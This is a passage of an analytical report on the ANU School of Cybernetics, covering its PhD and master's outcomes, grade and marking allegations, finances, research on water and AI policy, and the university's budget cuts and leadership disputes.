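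The PhD programme grew out of the master's. Half of the first cohort wanted to go on to a doctorate, which staff had not expected. The School had 15 PhD students in 2025, by Woroni's count. ANU School of Cybernetics' *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026) describes its first two doctoral graduates, who had both taken the master's. Lorenn Ruster developed and tested ways for entrepreneurial organisations to use AI responsibly. Ned Cooper studied how people can take part in machine-learning research and development, and is now a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University. His appointment is modest but useful evidence that a research group outside ANU valued the training.

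### Completion and grades

In mid-2026 Hare published figures from a whistleblower with internal ANU data. *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style*, in The Hare Report, reports that 121 people had enrolled in the master's since 2019 and 89 had graduated, which she calls a 30 per cent dropout rate.

That rate is too high on her own figures. The 32 people who had not graduated are 26 per cent of 121, and some of them may still have been studying. Hare also reports 15 students enrolled that semester and another eight who were active but not enrolled. If the total of 121 includes all 23 of these students, only nine people had left without the degree, about 9 per cent of the 98 who had either graduated or left. If it includes none of them, the rate is 26 per cent. The true figure is probably between the two, but Hare does not make clear whom the total includes.

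Some of those who left before finishing the master's may have a graduate certificate, which ANU offers only as an exit award to students who have completed the first semester's 24 units. All 16 members of the first cohort finished the master's, so anyone who left early was in a later cohort.

Between 2019 and 2024, 91 per cent of grades in the master's degree were high distinctions, the top grade, according to whistleblower data reported by Woroni. Another 7 per cent were distinctions and 2 per cent were credits. Nobody failed or received a bare pass. ANU told the newspaper that small cohorts like these "often have higher grades".

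Careful selection is a better explanation for the high grades than class size alone. Staff who choose 16 people from 174 should expect strong work. A small class's average varies more from year to year than a large one's, but it should do so in both directions. Staff may also mark students on what they learned from a project that failed. Even so, if nine grades in ten are the same, an employer can't use them to tell an excellent graduate from an adequate one. Such grades are also weak evidence that the School has a standard its students could fail to meet.

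More seriously, the whistleblower alleges that someone changed marks months after staff had posted them. Hare's article includes no reply from ANU on this point. The university treats marks as provisional until an examiners' meeting at the end of each semester, so a change before then would be routine, but one made months later would need another explanation.

In *Cybernetics marking anomaly concerns, Academic Board*, journalist Claire Fenwicke (2025) asked ANU for records of any decision to investigate the complaints, along with student and scholarship numbers. ANU found about 2,500 pages that might be relevant. In *Freedom Of Information Request 202500201*, its information officer, Peter Christensen (2025), estimated that assessing them would take at least 480 hours at five minutes a page, although that rate gives about 208 hours. He said he intended to refuse the request unless Fenwicke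 narrowed it. She did not reply within 14 days, so ANU treated the request as withdrawn and released nothing.

### Reaccreditation and graduates' careers

ANU reaccredited the degree for another five years in 2025. The School says the degree passed a thorough review, and quotes comments that the course was "absolutely exemplary" and that more universities "ought to be teaching this". This counts in the degree's favour, but the School chose the quotations and does not name the reviewers. It also does not say whether they looked at the grades, which the whistleblower had raised concerns about with the university's academic board that year.

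The School says its graduates have gone on to senior roles in digital technology, data and AI in government, non-profits and industry, and to PhDs at ANU and elsewhere, but it gives no numbers. It names some graduates, including Alison Kershaw of the first cohort, who won a science communication award, and Eryk Salvaggio, who writes about AI and human literacy. Danny Bettay, also of the first cohort, was a doctoral candidate at the School in 2026.

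Nobody appears to have independently surveyed what the graduates do. Even a good list of job titles would be hard to interpret, because the School selects people who already have a record of leadership, and some return to their previous employers. A fairer test would compare graduates with similar people who did not take the course. The 158 applicants the institute turned away in 2018 would be a good starting point, but nobody seems to have followed their careers.

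## From institute to School of Cybernetics

The institute became a permanent school, the ANU School of Cybernetics, on 1 January 2021, after two years of teaching the master's degree and during a round of budget cuts. In its own history, the school describes the change as a graduation.

### How a temporary institute became permanent

After the pandemic closed Australia's borders in 2020, ANU calculated that it still faced a gap of $103 million a year from 2021. The institute's college had planned to grow with the Reimagine money, but ANU set its 2021 budget at $53.3 million, over $13 million less than the plan had allowed. An external panel advised "radical rather than incremental change", and in October 2020 the college proposed to reorganise itself into three schools.

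Its innovation institutes had very different prospects. The Cyber Institute could not earn enough to cover its costs, and the college had already reduced it to a virtual institute in July. The Software Innovation Institute had research contracts but was only a year old. According to the proposal, the 3A Institute had strong interest in its courses, was beginning to do well at attracting outside research funding, and had achieved "reputational success".

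ANU received 97 responses from staff and others in about two weeks, according to its *Change Implementation Plan* (2020), and went ahead with the three schools. The college expected to lose 21 posts overall, so it was making the institute permanent while other staff were losing their jobs. This may have intensified later arguments about the School's cost.

The School kept the institute's master's degree, doctoral programme and six questions, and Bell stayed on as the School's first director. Unlike the institute, the School did not have a limited lifetime.

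In its publication *2022* (2022), the ANU School of Cybernetics called itself the university's first new school in more than 30 years. This is true only without counting two schools that the same college had set up in 2019 and 2020. One had no staff, and the other had no director or income.

The School formally launched almost two years after it opened. On 29 November 2022, Bell and the university's chancellor, Julie Bishop, opened its refurbished building before more than 200 people (ANU School of Cybernetics, *Launching Cybernetics at ANU*, 2022). By then Bell was also interim dean of the college, which had added "Cybernetics" to its name. The college has since become the College of Systems and Society, and the School is one of its six academic units.

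### What became of the new branch of engineering

For a while, the institute's first two descriptions of its goal were both in use. An article by Microsoft used the phrase "new applied science" and then quoted Bell on "a new branch of engineering". By early 2020, the engineering description was the institute's "guiding rule". Staff would teach, study and theorise the field "into existence", according to the 3A Institute's *Journey to a New Branch of Engineering* (2020).

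Cybernetics first entered the School's aims as a means of creating a new type of engineering. A profile of the School in Australasian Dance Collective's *Australian National University*, dating from after the 2021 change, still states that goal and says, "We don't know what this new type of engineering will be called yet". It also says the School is looking to cybernetics "as an approach".

Cybernetics was the 3A Institute's approach, and establishing it has since become the School's aim. In its research profile at ANU, the School says it wants "to establish Cybernetics as an important tool for navigating major societal transformations". It mentions the new branch of engineering mainly as something the 3A Institute worked on, and says that its own goal "remains" to help shape a safe, sustainable and responsible future. That goal is so general that almost any change of plan would be consistent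 with it.

The new wording is much less ambitious than a call for a new profession, since engineers, public servants or nurses can use a tool without changing their job titles. Cybernetics was about 75 years old when the School opened, so adopting it gave the School a literature and a history, but the School could no longer present the field as its own creation.

### Water, AI policy and the telegraph

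Water is a good subject for the School because rivers already combine technology, people and ecology. Katherine Daniell, the School's director since 2024, trained in engineering, arts and public policy and has worked on water governance for years. According to the School, recent research on water shows a need for cybernetic approaches "as basins become AI-enabled", that is, as software and sensors increasingly help to run whole river systems.

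Suppose software opens a river gate whenever an irrigator orders water, and the operator measures how much of the ordered water arrives on time. That score can improve while a wetland downstream dries out, because it counts only ordered water. A cybernetic approach might catch this problem, but hydrologists already know it well, so the School would have to show that cybernetics helps them find it earlier or resolve it better.

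Daniell is also one of 14 ANU investigators in a partnership with One Basin CRC, a research centre for the Murray–Darling river system. The partnership runs from 2022 to 2032 and gives the School a role in research with practical stakes. However, any results will belong to a large group, and most could reasonably be credited to hydrology.

The School's work on AI policy is closer to the institute's original purpose. In June 2026 Daniell, the recent doctoral graduate Lorenn Ruster and five co-authors published a paper on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for testing and handling dangerous capabilities in its models. They used the idea of affordances, which are the actions that a thing allows, encourages or discourages. A flat plate on a door, for example, encourages people to push. Applying the idea to a safety policy means examining what the text lets a company do as well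 as what it promises. The study, described in its title as a "proof-of-concept", tests the method on only one company's policy.

This extends the institute's assurance question from machines to the organisations that make them, which is sensible because an outsider can read a company's policy but usually can't inspect its models.

Bell and her colleagues also study the Overland Telegraph Line, which crossed Australia in the 19th century, as a cybernetic system. In 2023 eight researchers, including Bell and Daniell, spent under three months on a project that used "pre-histories" like this one to generate questions about future robots and AI. The method takes little time and can expose assumptions that people building a new system no longer notice. Like the fish traps, though, these cases don't test whether the questions work.

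### Advice and partners

Bell joined the National Science and Technology Council, which advises Australia's prime minister, at the end of 2018, before the School existed. At the School's 2022 launch, she discussed the cybernetic advice she gave the council with the journalist Brandon How. In *Cybernetics and the future of policy*, How describes her tools as feedback loops, circular causality and the "management of reciprocities", but he doesn't name any decision they changed.

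Although her framework had included indicators for years, she also told him that people in her field had to get better at studying metrics. An obvious measure is throughput, or how long something takes to get from one point in a system to another, but she thought real systems were more complicated.

Since then the School's staff have mostly given advice as members of larger groups. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics, Angie Abdilla was one of more than 100 contributors to the first International AI Safety Report, a review of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. In 2025 staff also helped write a white paper on early-warning systems for extreme weather, with co-authors from the World Economic Forum and the World Meteorological Organization. These invitations are evidence of the School's standing, but its own influence is hard to judge because it is difficult to separate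 one contributor's effect from the rest.

The School lists, without exact amounts, ten organisations that have each given it more than $10,000 since January 2021. They include Microsoft, KPMG, Meta's Australian arm, the Commonwealth Bank, the Department of Defence, the National Library and two foundations. The list omits CSIRO, whose digital arm Data61 was the institute's founding partner, and the Macquarie Group, one of the degree's first sponsors. Several donors build or buy the kinds of system the School examines, which gives the School access to real cases but also a reason to avoid embarrassing those donors.

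### Does it publish too little?

The student newspaper Woroni wrote that the School "produces little research" and that academics inside and outside ANU question its intellectual value. Woroni kept the sentence when it amended the article in January 2026. The article does not count the School's papers or compare the School with any other school.

The publication record contradicts the strongest version of the criticism. The School's profile at ANU lists three recent peer-reviewed papers, all from 2026:

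- the study of OpenAI's policy, at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing;
- an article in *Technology in Society* on a way of using affordances in technology foresight;
- a study of adolescent health across Asia and the Pacific, in a *Lancet* journal.

The first two clearly fit the School's work. The third comes from a large international collaboration on the burden of disease. Any count of papers would include it, but it shows little about cybernetics.

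A fair way to judge whether the School has published little research would be to compare its papers per academic with those of a school of similar age and subject. That count would mostly miss its work on exhibitions, workshops and a creative studio. The School has clearly published research, but the few papers here can't show whether it has published enough for a staff of its size. They also don't show whether researchers elsewhere use its methods, which matters most for a new field.

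### Looking for the new profession

In September 2026 the School marked the approaching centenary of the British cybernetician Stafford Beer with a deck of cards that draws on his maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. By that standard, whether a new kind of practitioner now exists matters more than how the School words its aims.

The master's degree still has no professional recognition from outside the university. The School no longer calls it an engineering degree, so has less reason to seek approval from the engineering profession. It has not set up a licence or register for cyberneticians as an alternative.

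Similar degrees elsewhere would be another sign, since the institute's five-year plan included a curriculum for other universities. Woroni calls the course "the world's only Master of Applied Cybernetics". If so, no other university has adopted the degree under that name in the seven years since the first class started. The Hare Report describes cybernetics elsewhere as much more technical, with more engineering, mathematics and physics. ANU's version gives more room to art, literature and Indigenous knowledge. Graduates of different universities could therefore call themselves cyberneticians but share little training, which is the problem that Forsythe's curriculum solved for computer science in 1968.

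Even the School did not mention a cybernetics degree when it advertised a tenure-track post in 2026. ANU's *Lecturer / Senior Lecturer / Associate Professor* asks for a background in AI, robotics, human-computer interaction, policy, design theory, futures studies or a related field, and applicants must explain how their expertise connects to cybernetics. The School had only two doctoral graduates by early 2026, so it could hardly have required a degree in the subject.

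Outside employers are a better test, because they have no stake in the field's success. Some have paid for scholarships or sent staff on short courses, so they see value in the ideas. It is unclear whether any of them advertise for a cybernetic practitioner by name, as a firm would for a civil engineer. So far, ANU has created a school and a degree, but there is little evidence of a separate profession.

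### The 2023 accounts

In mid-2026 The Hare Report published figures from confidential financial documents about the School and two others, which ANU had shared with its senior staff. In 2023 the School's total revenue from fees, philanthropy and research was $258,000, and its expenses were about $7 million. It had the equivalent of 28.2 full-time students.

| School, 2023 | Revenue | Expenses | Students | Result per student |
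|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $60 million | $35 million | 1,700 | $15,000 surplus |
| Music | $3 million | $6 million | 138 | $22,000 loss |
| Cybernetics | $258,000 | $7 million | 28.2 | $228,000 loss |

The documents list cybernetics expenses of $237,000 per student and revenue of $9,000, a gap of $228,000. The article also gives a subsidy of $238,000, which doesn't match those figures. The stated margin of minus 2,494 per cent implies total expenses of about $6.7 million for 28.2 students, which is consistent with $237,000 each. The total shortfall was therefore about $6.4 million. Covering it took the surplus from about 430 computing students, at $15,000 each.

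These figures do not measure the cost of teaching one student, because the School's expenses also include research, short courses and public events. Dividing all of those expenses by a very small number of students makes the loss per student look alarming. Cybernetics lost about twice as much as music in total, but ten times as much per student.

The low revenue is harder to explain away. Seven students paying the full domestic fee from 2021 would have brought in almost $250,000, nearly as much as the School received from all sources combined. The documents indicate that very few students paid it.

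A former senior academic explained the case for a subsidy to Hare. Universities are not-for-profit and use profitable courses to support others that matter academically or strategically. ANU sets budgets by college, so the college can spend part of computing's surplus on cybernetics. The academic saw a possible strategic case if the School attracted people from many disciplines and increased the number of master's and research students.

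The university had also expected this kind of expansion to lose money. The original business case for Reimagine, which ANU set out in 2020, projected a loss of $21.8 million for the whole college in 2023, so a deficit in a new school's third year did not by itself show that the plan had failed.

But fees from the degree cannot close a deficit this large while the School admits at most 20 students a year. Even if all 20 paid the overseas fee for 2027, they would bring in about $1.15 million. To close the gap, the School would need far more research money, donations or income from short courses, or a much smaller budget. Otherwise ANU would have to keep covering most of the costs because it thinks the work is worth the money.

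### Bell's cuts and the School's share of them

Bell became vice-chancellor in January 2024, and later that year her administration began Renew ANU, which aimed to save $250 million. The School of Music was among the units facing staff cuts, partly because its teaching was expensive. Critics thought this looked unfair because Bell's former school lost far more money per student.

The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that Bell protected the School. A reorganisation plan by ANU (2024) kept the School's college and five others, and proposed to abolish only one. The university later said, in answer to Senator David Pocock, that cybernetics had "contributed the largest budget cut" of the academic units in its college, including a fall of about 30 per cent in headcount. When Hare asked Bell for comment, Bell's lawyer sent that answer and a legal threat.

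According to a whistleblower's figures, the School's academic staff rose from 18 to 22 full-time equivalents between 2023 and September 2025, while its other staff fell from 20 to eight. The same figures show total staff falling by 21 per cent in the School and 19 per cent in computing, where all the losses were academic.

Both accounts could be right. A part-timer counts as one person in a headcount but as only a fraction of a full-time equivalent, and ANU may have used different dates. A budget cut also covers more than salaries. By the whistleblower's numbers, though, all of the net reduction was in support staff, so the School's academic staff did not shrink overall.

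Woroni counted 28 academics and 15 PhD students in 2025, one of the highest staff-to-student ratios on campus. The apology in its amended version also covered these ratios and the School's appointments, and the editors added that the School had seen substantial budget cuts. The amended version kept the criticism that some professors had no PhD and had done little research. ANU replied that the appointments had followed its procedures.

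The case for Renew ANU has since weakened. In June 2026 the national auditor found that the university's council had approved the savings target without clear evidence that it was needed or achievable, according to Times Higher Education's *ANU council approved massive savings ‘without evidence of need’* (2026). The council rejected the finding that it had not understood the problem. If the auditor is right, the comparison with music is a better reason to object to the haste of the music cuts than to close cybernetics.

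Bell resigned as vice-chancellor on 11 September 2025, after the cuts had faced long opposition. In *Message from the Chancellor*, Bishop (2025) told staff that Bell would take leave and then return to the School.

In January 2026 ANU reportedly suspended Bell from her professorship over an alleged irregular promotion at the School, according to Woroni, which cited Hare's reporting in The Saturday Paper. Future Campus' *The Week That Was* (2026) reports that on 25 March an independent investigator found that the three allegations were not substantiated, and that ANU reinstated her the next day. Hare's later article on the School's finances mentions the suspension but not the finding.

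### The School in late 2026

Daniell still runs the School. Her two-year term began in March 2024. The School called her its interim director in late 2025, but its page *Professor Katherine Daniell* now lists her as director. Bell remains a distinguished professor and, according to Hare, is on paid leave until January 2027.

The ANU School of Cybernetics, which grew out of an institute for managing AI, still teaches on a small scale and does a wide range of work. According to the School, its master's students showed their latest projects in October 2026. In November, it described a researcher's use of art and neuroscience to make hospitals friendlier for children.

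The university is still investing in the School while Renew ANU winds down. Applications closed on 15 September for a tenure-track post at the School paying up to $189,967 a year. The advertisement lists the School's goals, including to "generate sustainable funding for ANU".
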